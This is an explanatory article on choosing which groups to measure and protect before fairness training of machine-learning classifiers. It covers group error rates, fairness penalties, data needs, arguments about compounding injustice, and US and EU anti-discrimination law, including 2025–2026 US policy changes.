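# Choosing which groups to protect before fairness training, and how much data each group needs

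## What choosing groups before fairness training involves

A machine-learning classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into categories, such as abusive and acceptable comments, or loan applicants likely and unlikely to repay. Classifiers often make more mistakes about some groups of people than about others. Fairness training is meant to reduce those differences while the model is learning, and its usual form works only on groups that somebody has named beforehand. A group here is a set of people, or of examples about them, for which performance is measured separately. "Subpopulation" and "slice" mean the same thing in much of the literature.

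Before fairness training starts, a team has to decide which at-risk groups to measure and train for, and then find out whether its data hold enough examples of each. A group is at risk if history, expected use or earlier measurement gives reason to expect that the system will make worse errors on it, or that errors will harm it more. Such a group may be defined by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or disability on which the law forbids discrimination, or it may have no legal protection. For example, Fairlearn's *Performing a Fairness Assessment*, a guide to an open-source toolkit for measuring differences between groups, suggests that the makers of a speech-transcription system consider speakers of a regional dialect.

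### How an average hides a failing group

Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) give a simple example in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*. A test set holds 100 examples, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. The system gets every A example right and every B example wrong, so its overall accuracy is 90% even though it is useless to everyone in group B. Overall accuracy is an average weighted by group size, so failures on a smaller group affect it less. If a group makes up 1% of the test set, getting every example from that group wrong lowers overall accuracy by only one percentage point. Disaggregated evaluation reveals these failures by measuring performance separately for each group. Barocas and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration similarly requires separate clinical trial results by race, gender and age.

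Even capable models can still detect hate speech less reliably for some groups than for others. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four large language models as hate speech detectors, using 421 sentence templates that could each take the name of any of seven groups. All four models scored above 0.95 on balanced accuracy over the full test suite. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on hateful and on non-hateful statements, so it corrects for an imbalance between those two labels but not for an imbalance between groups. Despite their high scores, two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about the other six groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Giving the models a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic produced no statistically significant improvement.

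### The confusion matrix and its rates

Accuracy also counts errors equally even when they do different kinds of harm. A confusion matrix separates them by counting four outcomes, based on whether each example is truly positive or negative and whether the classifier marks it positive or negative. In an invented example, a classifier flags abusive comments, so "positive" means abusive. Its test set has 1,100 comments, 100 of which mention a disability.

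| | No mention of disability | Mention of disability | All comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive, flagged (true positives) | 160 | 15 | 175 |
| Abusive, missed (false negatives) | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Acceptable, flagged (false positives) | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Acceptable, left alone (true negatives) | 760 | 60 | 820 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 75% | 79.5% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 25% | 6.8% |
| Selection rate | 20% | 35% | 21.4% |
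| Accuracy | 92% | 75% | 90.5% |

The true positive rate is the share of abusive comments that the classifier flags. Among comments that mention a disability, it flags 15 of the 20 abusive ones, or 75%. The false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable comments that the classifier flags, here 20 of 80, or 25%. The selection rate is the share of all comments that it flags, here 35 of 100. Each rate has its own denominator, which matters a good deal when groups are small.

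In the table, the classifier wrongly flags one in four acceptable comments that mention a disability, five times the rate for other acceptable comments. The overall false positive rate, 6.8%, looks harmless. Because 20% of comments in both groups are abusive, the difference in selection rates comes entirely from the classifier's errors. When true rates of abuse differ between groups, unequal selection rates are harder to interpret, because an error-free classifier would produce them too.

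Which error rate matters most depends on the harm each error causes. *Fairness Indicators*, a guide from the machine-learning library TensorFlow, recommends watching both false positives and false negatives in comment moderation, since false positives silence people and false negatives leave abuse up. The same group can suffer from both. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services often relied on identity words such as "black" to predict hate. The services flagged too much content related to Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people, but missed hate expressed in coded language, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people.

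### What a fairness objective does

Ordinary training adjusts a model to lower its loss, a number that grows as predictions depart from the correct labels. A fairness objective adds a second term:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × gap between the named groups

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to narrow the gap. If the gap is the difference in false positive rates, it is |0.25 − 0.05| = 0.20 in the table, and with λ = 0.5 the penalty is 0.10. With more than two groups, there are more differences to add up. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) describes one solution, which is to compare each group with the overall population. A developer can also use a constraint, choosing the model with the lowest ordinary loss among those whose gap stays under a set limit. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* calls requirements of this type parity constraints.

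In practice, the penalty rarely uses the counted error rates themselves. A classifier flags every comment that scores above a threshold, so a slight change in the model usually leaves the counts unchanged, and training needs a quantity that responds to slight changes. *Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification* (2017) therefore used each example's distance from the decision boundary. Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, compared the groups' scores on truly negative examples, an approach they named MinDiff.

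The choice of fairness penalty affects how much accuracy a model loses. Prost and colleagues used census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, with men and women as the groups. Penalising the correlation between score and sex more heavily cut the gap in false positive rates from 0.14 to 0.02, but also cut accuracy from 85% to 65%. Penalising the difference between men's and women's full score distributions instead brought the gap below 0.01 and kept accuracy above 83%.

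A gap between groups can shrink because the higher rate falls or because the lower rate rises, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two. In tests on tabular data, *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) found that fairness methods tended to lower the selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate of the most privileged group, and to raise all three for the two least privileged groups. It contrasts this with earlier work on images and language, where the methods mostly made results worse for the best-off group without helping the worst-off.

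### What happens to a group nobody named

The penalty covers only the groups on the list. Suppose 50 of the 800 acceptable comments in the table's first column mention Islam, and the classifier wrongly flags 15 of them. Their false positive rate is 30%, worse than the rate for comments about disability. The column's rate is still 40 out of 800, or 5%, and the gap is still 0.20. The penalty would be the same however those 40 errors were distributed within the column, so it doesn't push the classifier to flag fewer of these 50 comments. Training could even narrow the gap by adding false positives among them.

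Real attributes also overlap, so a correction for one group can affect others. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses pay as an example. Being a woman and caring for children are correlated, and both can lower a salary, so correcting for gender alone may leave men who care for children worse off.

In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) applied 11 methods to five data sets, correcting for one attribute, such as sex, and then measuring gaps on another, such as race. The gap on the other attribute widened in 57.5% of scenarios on average. A method that changed this gap at random would widen it about half the time, so it is more informative that the widening was both statistically significant and large in 29.1% of scenarios on average.

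How fairness training affects an attribute left out of it depends on the method. In *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025) compared seven methods, including two of their own. Two methods that add synthetic training examples roughly doubled the selection-rate gap on the attribute left out. The other five changed the left-out gaps by less than 5%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to the way adding or removing examples disturbs the correlations among all the features, including those unrelated to the group being helped.

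Language models show similar side effects. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three small models to avoid gender stereotypes in multiple-choice questions, and overall results improved for most of the other attributes too. But on questions where the text gave too little information for any answer except "unknown", all three models got significantly worse about physical appearance, and there were declines for sexual orientation and disability as well. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tried four techniques on ten models and frequently found that reducing one kind of stereotype strengthened another. So leaving a group off the list does not guarantee harm to it, but it does remove the direct protection, and unless somebody measures that group anyway, nobody will know which way it went. (Some methods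 need no list and look for the examples on which a model does badly.)

### Why a small group makes the penalty noisy

The penalty may still do little for a named group that has few examples. Training normally computes the loss on one small random batch of data at a time and adjusts the model after each, so the gap in any batch depends on which group members are in it. In the table, 80 of the 1,100 acceptable comments mention a disability, about 7%. If the training data had the same mix, a batch of 32 would contain two or three of them on average, and about one batch in eleven would contain none. With two such comments in a batch, the group's false positive rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

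*Metrizing Fairness* (2022) proves that its penalty is biased when estimated from a sample, so averaging over many samples does not remove all of the error. For example, when a penalty uses the absolute difference between two groups' rates, groups with identical true rates will usually look unequal in a small batch. Chance differences in opposite directions don't cancel, because the absolute value makes them all positive.

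Experiments differ somewhat on how much batch size matters. In *fairret* (2023), the average penalty came close to its full-data value only at batches of about 1,024 examples, and in very small batches it became mostly meaningless because some groups were missing. *FairGrad* (2022), using a different method on photographs of faces, learned a fair model at every batch size tried, though it still recommends larger batches. *FairNVT* (2026) suggests that the effect depends partly on how imbalanced the groups are. Cutting the batch from 256 to 64 made little difference when the two groups were 57% and 43% of the data, but performance on the main task fell noticeably when they were 77% and 23%. The measured gaps between groups shrank in the second case, probably because the model had moved closer to guessing, which treats both groups alike.

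Larger batches help only up to a point. If the whole training set has 40 examples of a group, no batch can include more than 40 different ones.

### The order of work

The steps below put the choice of groups well ahead of training, and most of the labour falls in the first four.

1. **List candidate groups.** Fairlearn's assessment guide starts one step earlier, with the harms the system could do, which is sensible because the people at risk from a wrongly deleted comment may not be the people at risk from a missed threat.
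2. **Obtain group labels**, the record of which group each example belongs to. TensorFlow's *MinDiff Requirements* warns that its method will not work effectively where the group has no clear definition or where developers cannot reliably tell who belongs to it.
3. **Check the counts**, by group and by true label.
4. **Measure each group** on examples kept out of training, after tuning the model in the ordinary way. An untuned model may have gaps that ordinary tuning would remove.
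5. **Decide which gaps to train against.** Some will be too uncertain to act on, and others may do little harm. Every gap added to the objective competes with the ordinary loss and with the other gaps.
6. **Train** with the fairness objective.
7. **Measure again**, covering every group on the original list, including those left out of the objective.

The third step is easy to do badly. Fairlearn's worked example has 18 people in three groups, and its table shows a false positive rate of 100% for one group and 0% for another, the widest gap possible. The table also includes group sizes of four and six, to warn readers about random noise. But the false positive rate uses only the truly negative cases, and the underlying data contain two of those in the first group and one in the second, so the 100-point gap is based on three people.

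### Enough to measure, enough to train on

"Enough data" means two different things in this work. To measure how a model performs on a group, a team needs enough held-out examples with the relevant true label that chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gap of the size it cares about. In the comment table, the true positive rate for comments about disability is calculated from only 20 abusive comments. One more correct flag would raise it from 75% to 80% and erase the difference from the other group, so that difference is uninformative. The false positive rate is calculated from 80 comments, so one comment changes it by 1.25 points, and a gap of 20 points is hard to attribute to chance. Standard formulas can be used to calculate the sample size needed.

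To train on a group, a team needs enough examples to keep the penalty reasonably steady from batch to batch, and enough variety among them for what the model learns to carry over to new cases. No comparably simple formula gives the amount of data needed. According to TensorFlow's requirements page, it varies significantly with the model, the data and the method's settings.

The two needs also compete for the same comments. A model can do well on examples it trained on and still fail on new ones, so comments used for training can't also be used to test it. A team with only 100 labelled comments about disability, in the proportions shown in the table, might train on 80 and hold back 20 for testing. About 16 of those 20 would be acceptable comments, and each one wrongly flagged would add more than six points to the measured false positive rate.

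## Choosing groups by history of discrimination and by law

Teams usually start their first list of candidate groups with people whom employers, lenders, schools or the police have treated unjustly. That history is a reason to expect a model to make more errors about these people, because models learn from records that the same institutions produced. It is also a reason to expect each error to do more harm, because the person affected is already worse off.

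### How past treatment gets into the records

Injustice can make records inaccurate, and it can also shape the facts that accurate records contain. Hellman (2020) bases her account of unfair prediction on this distinction in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*. Most of the examples in the table are hers, but the one about medical spending comes from Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*.

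| Record | Past treatment | Effect on the data |
|---|---|---|
| Performance reviews | Managers rated women and minority staff below equally good colleagues | False: understates their work |
| Arrests | Police watched Black people more closely | Misleading: overstates the difference in crime |
| Spending on a patient's care | White patients used more care than others who were equally sick | True, but a poor measure of need |
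| Salary, credit history | Employers turned Black applicants away | True, and carries the effects of discrimination |
| Skills on leaving school | The state gave schools in poor areas less money | True, and carries the effects of underfunding |

False records can leave a fairness objective with no effect. Suppose 100 men and 100 women all do their jobs well, but biased managers rate 30 of the women as poor performers. A model that reproduces the ratings exactly makes no errors against its training labels, so the gap in true positive rates is zero and a penalty on that gap adds nothing to the loss. Measured against actual performance, the true positive rate is 100% for men and 70% for women. A penalty on the gap in selection rates would apply to this 30-point difference, but it would apply equally to a difference that reflected real performance.

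When the records are true, making a model more accurate does not correct the injustice they reflect. If bad schools left some applicants with weaker skills, a perfectly accurate model will select fewer of them and show no difference in error rates between groups. Hellman concludes that computer scientists who equate fairness with accuracy will miss this kind of injustice, which she expects to matter more as data collection improves.

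Eidelson gives a reason to expect a model's errors to fall unevenly across groups even when the data are accurate. People from a disadvantaged group who would do well tend to share fewer traits with other high performers, and more with low performers, so a model that selects the people most likely to do well will underrate them more often. This is a general argument about prediction, so a team still has to measure whether its own model makes these errors.

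### The argument about compounding injustice

Hellman's moral claim concerns people who had no part in the original wrong. It runs as follows.

1. Someone suffers an injustice, and it leaves effects such as poor skills, low pay or bad health.
2. A later decision-maker takes the injustice, or its immediate effects, as a reason for treating that person worse.
3. The decision adds to the original harm or entrenches it.
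4. The decision-maker therefore bears some responsibility for the added harm, and this counts as a moral reason against the decision.
5. Other reasons can outweigh it.

Hellman's first example is Amy, whose partner abuses her. Abuse raises her risk of death, so a life insurer that prices accurately will charge her more, and the abuse then costs her money too. The insurer's reason for charging more is the abuse itself. In the second example, an employer turns down Aliyah because she lacks skills that her underfunded school never taught. The employer's reason is an effect of the injustice, but Hellman thinks this is still enough to implicate the employer in it, because employers choose their own criteria and how much weight to give each one.

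The third example is the most relevant to machine learning. Darnell earns little because employers discriminated against him. A lender knows that judging applicants by income excludes many Black borrowers, so it uses machine learning to find other predictors and chooses credit history, health and marital status. But low pay may have damaged his credit, the stress of discrimination may have damaged his health, and men with low pay are less likely to marry. Replacing a feature affected by discrimination can therefore introduce others affected by the same discrimination.

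Hellman (2017), in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, takes the idea from a 1969 appeals court decision against a seniority system that kept Black workers out of better-paid jobs.

Hellman thinks this reason is strong enough that insurers should not charge abuse victims more, though she accepts that an insurer acting alone might lose customers and that a law may be necessary. In hiring and lending, she accepts that it may help only applicants who fall just short. For a classifier, those are the people whose scores lie near the threshold.

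### Objections and replies

A lender rarely knows why a correlation exists. Women may earn less than men because of discrimination, for other reasons, or both. Hellman replies that decision-makers have to act on their best evidence, and that the reason against a decision gets weaker as injustice becomes a less likely explanation. She also considers bad luck, such as when a parole board might count it against a prisoner that his father and brother are in jail, even if nobody wronged him. She allows that compounding misfortune may be a problem too. Accepting this would greatly expand a list of protected groups, adding people with inherited illnesses or chaotic childhoods.

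Eidelson agrees that accurate predictions can be morally troubling, but denies that the history behind a person's disadvantage explains why. Suppose a state gives prisoners a personality test before deciding on early release, and childhood abuse has made one prisoner's result worse. The state would care about the same trait in a world without child abuse. Eidelson thinks it owes this prisoner what it owes anyone else who is equally badly off, equally responsible for his situation and equally dangerous. He suggests that Amy's case feels different because an insurer that uses the abuse as a pricing variable seems to accept the abuse. Hellman's point about Aliyah's employer, that criteria chosen against a background of injustice are not neutral, partly answers him. In a direct reply that Eidelson quotes, she keeps her view and suggests that their intuitions may simply differ.

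Some of the appeal of *Compounding* may also come from a simpler idea. *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* argues that a separate "proportionality duty" fully explains what is wrong with compounding injustice when the decision shows no disrespect. Eidelson similarly points to the reason not to add to the burdens of people who are already badly off, whatever the cause.

Eidelson's own explanation is about future effects. He calls inequality "patterned" when it lines up with a visible identity such as race. Employers then use the identity as a clue to skill, and members of the group see less point in acquiring skills they don't expect to be rewarded for, so the clue becomes more accurate. Segregated neighbourhoods and social networks spread the harm. A selection rule that preserves the pattern does harm through these effects, even if nobody has wronged the applicant. Because the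 argument depends on consequences, it can also favour a strict rule. If looser lending criteria led many new Black borrowers into foreclosure, Eidelson would count that against loosening them.

Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, objects more generally to focusing on groups, because distributive justice concerns individuals and rules about indirect discrimination compare group averages, ignoring how benefits and harms fall within each group. Eidelson answers that a pattern consists of individuals and matters because of what it does to their lives. That seems right as a defence of counting by group, but in practice an average over "women" or "Black applicants" can still hide a badly served minority within the group, just as overall accuracy can.

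The two theories protect different groups. Hellman's covers survivors of domestic abuse and pupils of any race from unjustly funded schools. Eidelson's applies less well to abuse survivors, because strangers usually can't identify them, but it covers women kept out of prison-guard jobs by a minimum height rule, although no earlier injustice made them shorter. It also covers a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa who has suffered little racial injustice herself but gets a lower score from a model because she is Black. In the United States, both theories cover race and sex, so the choice between them matters mainly for other groups.

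### What the law lists

Legislatures have turned part of this history into lists of protected attributes. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the central US law on discrimination at work, names race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Later employment statutes added age, disability and genetic information. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has a separate list for lenders. European Union directives set a minimum that each member state must write into national law, and their lists vary by field.

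| Attribute | US employment | US credit | EU employment | EU goods and services, including credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Religion | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Age | From 40 | Yes, for adults | Yes | No |
| Disability | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Sexual orientation | As part of "sex" | Not by name | Yes | No |
| Genetic information | Yes | No | No | No |
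| Marital status | No | Yes | No | No |
| Income from public assistance | No | Yes | No | No |

A European bank that uses one model to hire staff and another to approve loans therefore has six attributes to consider for the hiring model and two for the loan model, unless national law adds more. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a much longer, open-ended list that includes language, property and social origin. But the Charter is addressed to EU institutions, and to member states when they apply EU law, so it gives private developers less direction.

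None of the four columns includes caste, dialect or low income. US credit law protects people who receive public assistance, but this leaves out low-paid workers who receive none. Lawyers can sometimes get protection for an unlisted group by linking it to a listed attribute, for instance by treating a dialect as a marker of race. Local governments occasionally extend the list, as Seattle did when it added caste in 2023.

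Insurers had an accurate statistical reason to charge survivors of domestic abuse more, and general discrimination law did not list survivors as a protected group. Hellman cites a count of 42 states that have passed separate laws against at least some kinds of insurance discrimination toward them. A developer who had copied the attributes in Title VII would not have measured how a model treats this group.

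### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, as when an employer rejects an applicant for being a woman. Disparate impact arises when a rule that doesn't mention a protected attribute excludes one group more than another without adequate justification. Outside the United States, the usual names are direct and indirect discrimination.

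The doctrine of disparate impact comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel recounts in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). A power company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for employment. Both requirements excluded Black applicants more often than white applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that Title VII prohibited the requirements.

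A single email can prove disparate treatment. Disparate impact is a claim about how often a rule excludes people, so proving it generally takes counts by group. Suppose a screening model passes 120 of 400 men and 36 of 200 women. The selection rates are 30% and 18%, and the women's rate is 60% of the men's, below the four-fifths that US regulators have used as a rule of thumb. Nobody could learn this from any one rejection, or calculate it without knowing which applicants were women. (Disability law is an exception, because it also covers a test that screens out one disabled individual.)

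Showing a gap is only the start of a Title VII claim, which has three steps.

1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that serves its purpose with less impact.

The first step also determines whom to count. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that most cannery workers were nonwhite and most workers in other jobs were white. The Supreme Court rejected the comparison because it did not show which hiring practice had produced the difference. For a screening model, the relevant counts are the numbers of people it passed and rejected, because the make-up of the final workforce also depends on who applied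 and on every later stage of hiring.

### The US position in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. Allen and Timko, in *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*, report that on 30 September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, stopped investigating complaints that involve only disparate impact. The disparate-impact provision that Congress added to Title VII in 1991 is still law.

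The EEOC's chair asked the Justice Department whether the disparate-impact provisions, as the commission applied them, were constitutional. On 9 June 2026 the department's Office of Legal Counsel answered that they were not. It proposed to save the statute by reading it narrowly. An employer would need only a rational business purpose for a practice, the worker would have to prove that this practice caused the gap, and any alternative would have to work equally well. The Office presumes that background checks, aptitude tests and SAT scores are related to the job. Under that standard, a hiring model with any real predictive accuracy would probably pass. The opinion expressly excludes age discrimination from its analysis.

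Federal agencies customarily follow the Office's opinions, but the opinions do not bind courts or states and cannot repeal a statute. Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves. But courts may come to agree with the Office, which relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act to impose liability only when circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

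The EEOC has continued to roll back its own rules. *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) reports that the agency voted in October 2026 to withdraw its 2012 advice on screening applicants with criminal histories. A larger change would be rescinding the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978 and which treat a selection procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. A proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review by October 2026, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but the proposal alone does not repeal them.

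On 8 December the commission also voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to file annual reports on the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The commission had used those reports to look for signs of discrimination. Companies can still collect this data, but the commission will no longer receive it.

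Four states have moved the other way. Allen and Timko list rules that took effect between October 2025 and January 2026:

- **California** wrote disparate impact into its employment rules and adopted the Uniform Guidelines. Employers can point to their own testing for bias, and their efforts to reduce it, as part of a defence.
- **New York** provided that a discriminatory effect can establish a violation without any discriminatory motive.
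- **New Jersey** adopted disparate-impact rules under which a worker can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, even one that is not equally effective.
- **Illinois** prohibited employers' use of AI that has a discriminatory effect, intended or not.

### Whether the rules press employers to decide by race

In its constitutional argument, the Office claims that nearly every hiring practice has a disparate impact on some group. An employer that could be liable for any such gap has a motive to track its results by race and change its practices until the gaps no longer put it at risk. The Office argues that changing a practice for that reason is itself racial discrimination, and that the Constitution bars the government from pressing employers to do what the government may not do directly.

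The Office's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White firefighters in New Haven did better than others on a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The white firefighters sued, and the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the city had discriminated against them because of race (Oxford Faculty of Law, *What is Indirect Discrimination?*).

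The case supports both sides. New Haven clearly felt the pressure that the Office of Legal Counsel describes. But the city had no strong basis in evidence for thinking that a disparate-impact suit would succeed, so the law did not require it to discard the exam, and it lost the case for doing so. The Office acknowledges this and replies that the episode shows how employers overreact even where no liability exists.

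Defenders of disparate impact argue that employers can respond differently to a test with lopsided results, by showing that it predicts performance or by finding a better one. Neither requires them to favour an applicant by race. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026), former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows argues that the doctrine is a check on whether any screening device measures what the job requires, and that it protects qualified workers of every background.

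The disagreement is then partly about how burdensome validation is. The Office counts between 19 and 34 "essential" documentation requirements for a validation study under the Uniform Guidelines, depending on the type of study, and argues that employers will adjust their numbers because that is easier than validating. This is plausible, but the Office cites court opinions and legal scholarship rather than data on how often employers do so. If validation is the burden, simpler validation rules would reduce some of the pressure on employers to adjust their numbers, without making almost any rational practice lawful.

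The underlying dispute, which a more efficient validation process would not settle, is about what a gap means. The Office treats a gap as a clue to hidden intent, so an innocent explanation removes the concern. Hellman and Eidelson hold that a gap can be objectionable even when everyone involved meant well.

### What this means for a training objective

This dispute doesn't prevent a developer from measuring performance by group. Even the Office of Legal Counsel accepts group statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination, although it objects that checking every practice for adverse impact brings race into decisions that would otherwise ignore it. Using the results to change a model is legally riskier, and the risk depends on how the developer changes it.

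Eidelson quotes economists who advise leaving the prediction alone and setting different score thresholds for different groups. In US hiring, this is the clearest legal problem, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cutoffs on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

A fairness objective works earlier, during training, and can produce a single model with one threshold for everybody. In *Ricci* the Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Training is more like designing a test than like discarding results people have already earned. The Office, however, maintains that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. A penalty on selection-rate gaps is open to that objection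 because it pushes the model towards equal proportions. A penalty on gaps in true positive rates is easier to defend as a correction of mistakes about qualified people, but it is uncertain how courts would treat either penalty.

Training can also supply evidence for the third step of a Title VII claim. Each value of λ, the weight on the fairness penalty, produces a model that an employer could have used instead. In their census experiment, Prost and colleagues nearly closed a gap with little loss of accuracy. If a hiring model could do the same for a gap in selection rates, the Office would probably say that the fairer version was not equally effective. In New Jersey, the worker could win the case with the same model. Hellman wants developers to direct their algorithms explicitly towards predictors with less disparate impact. If that greatly reduces accuracy, she argues, the size of the loss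 shows how heavily the predictions depend on past injustice.

A team need not use the legal categories for measurement. The Office calls groupings such as "Asian" and "Hispanic" overbroad and arbitrary, and uses this to argue against racial preferences. In measurement, the same criticism is a reason to divide the categories further where there is enough data. For many systems, including most comment classifiers, employment and credit law provide no list of groups.

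Recording why each group is on the list helps the team choose a remedy. If biased managers underrated women, the team needs to correct the labels before any penalty on error rates can work. If bad schools left applicants with weaker skills, better labels won't help them, so the team has to decide whether to change what the model selects for and how much accuracy to give up. Where a statute is the only reason for including a group, the team may find no gap worth training against when it measures.

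## Choosing groups by who will use the system or be affected by it

A list of groups drawn from history and law is much the same for every product sold in a country, but the people who use a product, and the people it is used to judge, vary far more. Some groups that fare badly have no history of injustice and no legal protection. For example, Barocas and colleagues note that glasses and facial hair both affect how well face recognition works. A team finds groups like these by forecasting who will encounter the system, in what setting, and which of its errors will hurt them.

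### Forecasting users

Forecasting who will be affected starts with where the model will be used, because the same model can do different harm in different places. TensorFlow's guide gives the example of a model that scores comments for toxicity. On a website that filters out high-scoring comments, a false positive blocks someone's harmless comment, but on a demonstration page where visitors type a sentence to see its score, the visitor only sees a score that is too high.

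For each setting, the team then lists the people involved. In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021) use the term "direct stakeholders" for everyone who operates a system or could be directly affected by someone else's use of it, by choice or not. The customers who pay for the system may or may not be among them. One team in their study was building a fraud detection system for money-transfer companies, and the system's errors affect different parties.

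| Party | Relation to the system | Harmful error |
|---|---|---|
| Person sending money | The system judges them, and they don't operate it | A false positive stops an honest transfer |
| Transfer company | Buys and runs it | False positives drive away customers, and false negatives let fraud through |
| Government auditor | Checks the company's transactions | A false negative hides fraud |

The last step is to ask whose circumstances make each error more likely. A model trained mainly on small domestic transfers may wrongly flag a payment from someone who sends most of a month's wages abroad at once. That risk would be enough to put migrant workers on the list of groups to measure.

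TensorFlow's guide advises measuring as many groups as the product may affect, because nobody can be sure in advance where its performance will differ. It tells teams that are unsure to consider the different people likely to use the product, and to look especially at race, ethnicity, gender, nationality, income, sexual orientation and disability. Income is a useful addition to the attributes listed in discrimination law. The guide also recommends consulting sociolinguists, anthropologists and members of the populations concerned. It warns that finding no problem in the groups tested doesn't mean the product works for everyone.

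### Past or future users, exploratory or confirmatory tests

Testing groups takes more work than listing them, and how many a team can test depends on what it wants to conclude. Barocas and colleagues raise two questions that a team should settle first.

The choice of groups depends partly on whether the evaluation concerns people who have already encountered the system or people who may encounter it later. Journalists at ProPublica examined the risk scores that a program called COMPAS had already given to particular criminal defendants. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compared commercial face recognition systems to learn how they perform more generally. People who have already encountered a system are usually easier to study because its own records cover them. A team training a new model has no such records and needs a substitute. Researchers tested candidate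 models for scoring risk in child welfare cases on earlier records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, before the county put such models into use. This works only if future cases resemble past ones, and a company entering a new market may not have any comparable records.

The other question is whether the evaluation is exploratory or confirmatory. An exploratory evaluation looks for possible gaps, while a confirmatory one tests for a gap that the team named beforehand and has to rule out other explanations, which is hard. For example, NIST found that programs failed to match two photographs of the same person more often when that person was Asian than when the person was Black or white, but noted that the cause may have been a difference in how much time had passed between the two photographs.

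The most conclusive way to deal with a factor like this is to measure every group at several values of the factor, which multiplies the data needed. Six groups of speakers, three types of microphone and three levels of background noise make 54 combinations, and each needs enough recordings. Splitting each group into three age bands raises the number to 162. For this reason, Barocas and colleagues consider confirmatory evaluation most feasible for a few particularly salient groups, in settings where few other factors affect performance. They regard most well-known disaggregated evaluations as exploratory.

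Exploration can cover many more groups, but it produces false alarms. Suppose a team runs 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the model has no real gaps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

A team can combine the two by roughly measuring every group on its list, then collecting new data to test the few where a gap looks large or would do serious harm. The data must be new because a gap that arose by chance will still appear in the same examples. A gap that reappears in new data is a much better candidate for a fairness objective.

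### What practitioners do

Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) interviewed 35 practitioners on commercial teams and surveyed 267 for *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*. They found that the solutions in the research literature often didn't match the problems teams faced. Madaio and colleagues later studied more closely how teams choose groups.

Their study involved 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies, who worked on products such as chatbots, text prediction and speech-to-text. The researchers interviewed a manager from each team, and seven teams then attended two 90-minute workshops to plan a disaggregated evaluation. The researchers encouraged the teams to continue planning during the two to six weeks between workshops, but none had discussed the evaluation by the second one. The study recruited some participants through message boards about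 AI fairness, so the average team may well do less.

In the workshops, each team named more stakeholders than one evaluation could cover, with little agreement about which to keep. Madaio and colleagues found four main reasons for prioritizing a group. The table's last column combines their concerns with some inference.

| Reason | How teams applied it | Whom it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | Guess how bad an error is, sometimes multiplying by the group's share of users | Large groups |
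| Ease | Pick groups with data at hand, or gaps that look quick to fix | Groups the company already works with |
| Publicity | Imagine the headline or the viral post | People who can publicise a complaint |
| Customers and markets | Follow the company's order of business priorities | Groups that already buy the product |

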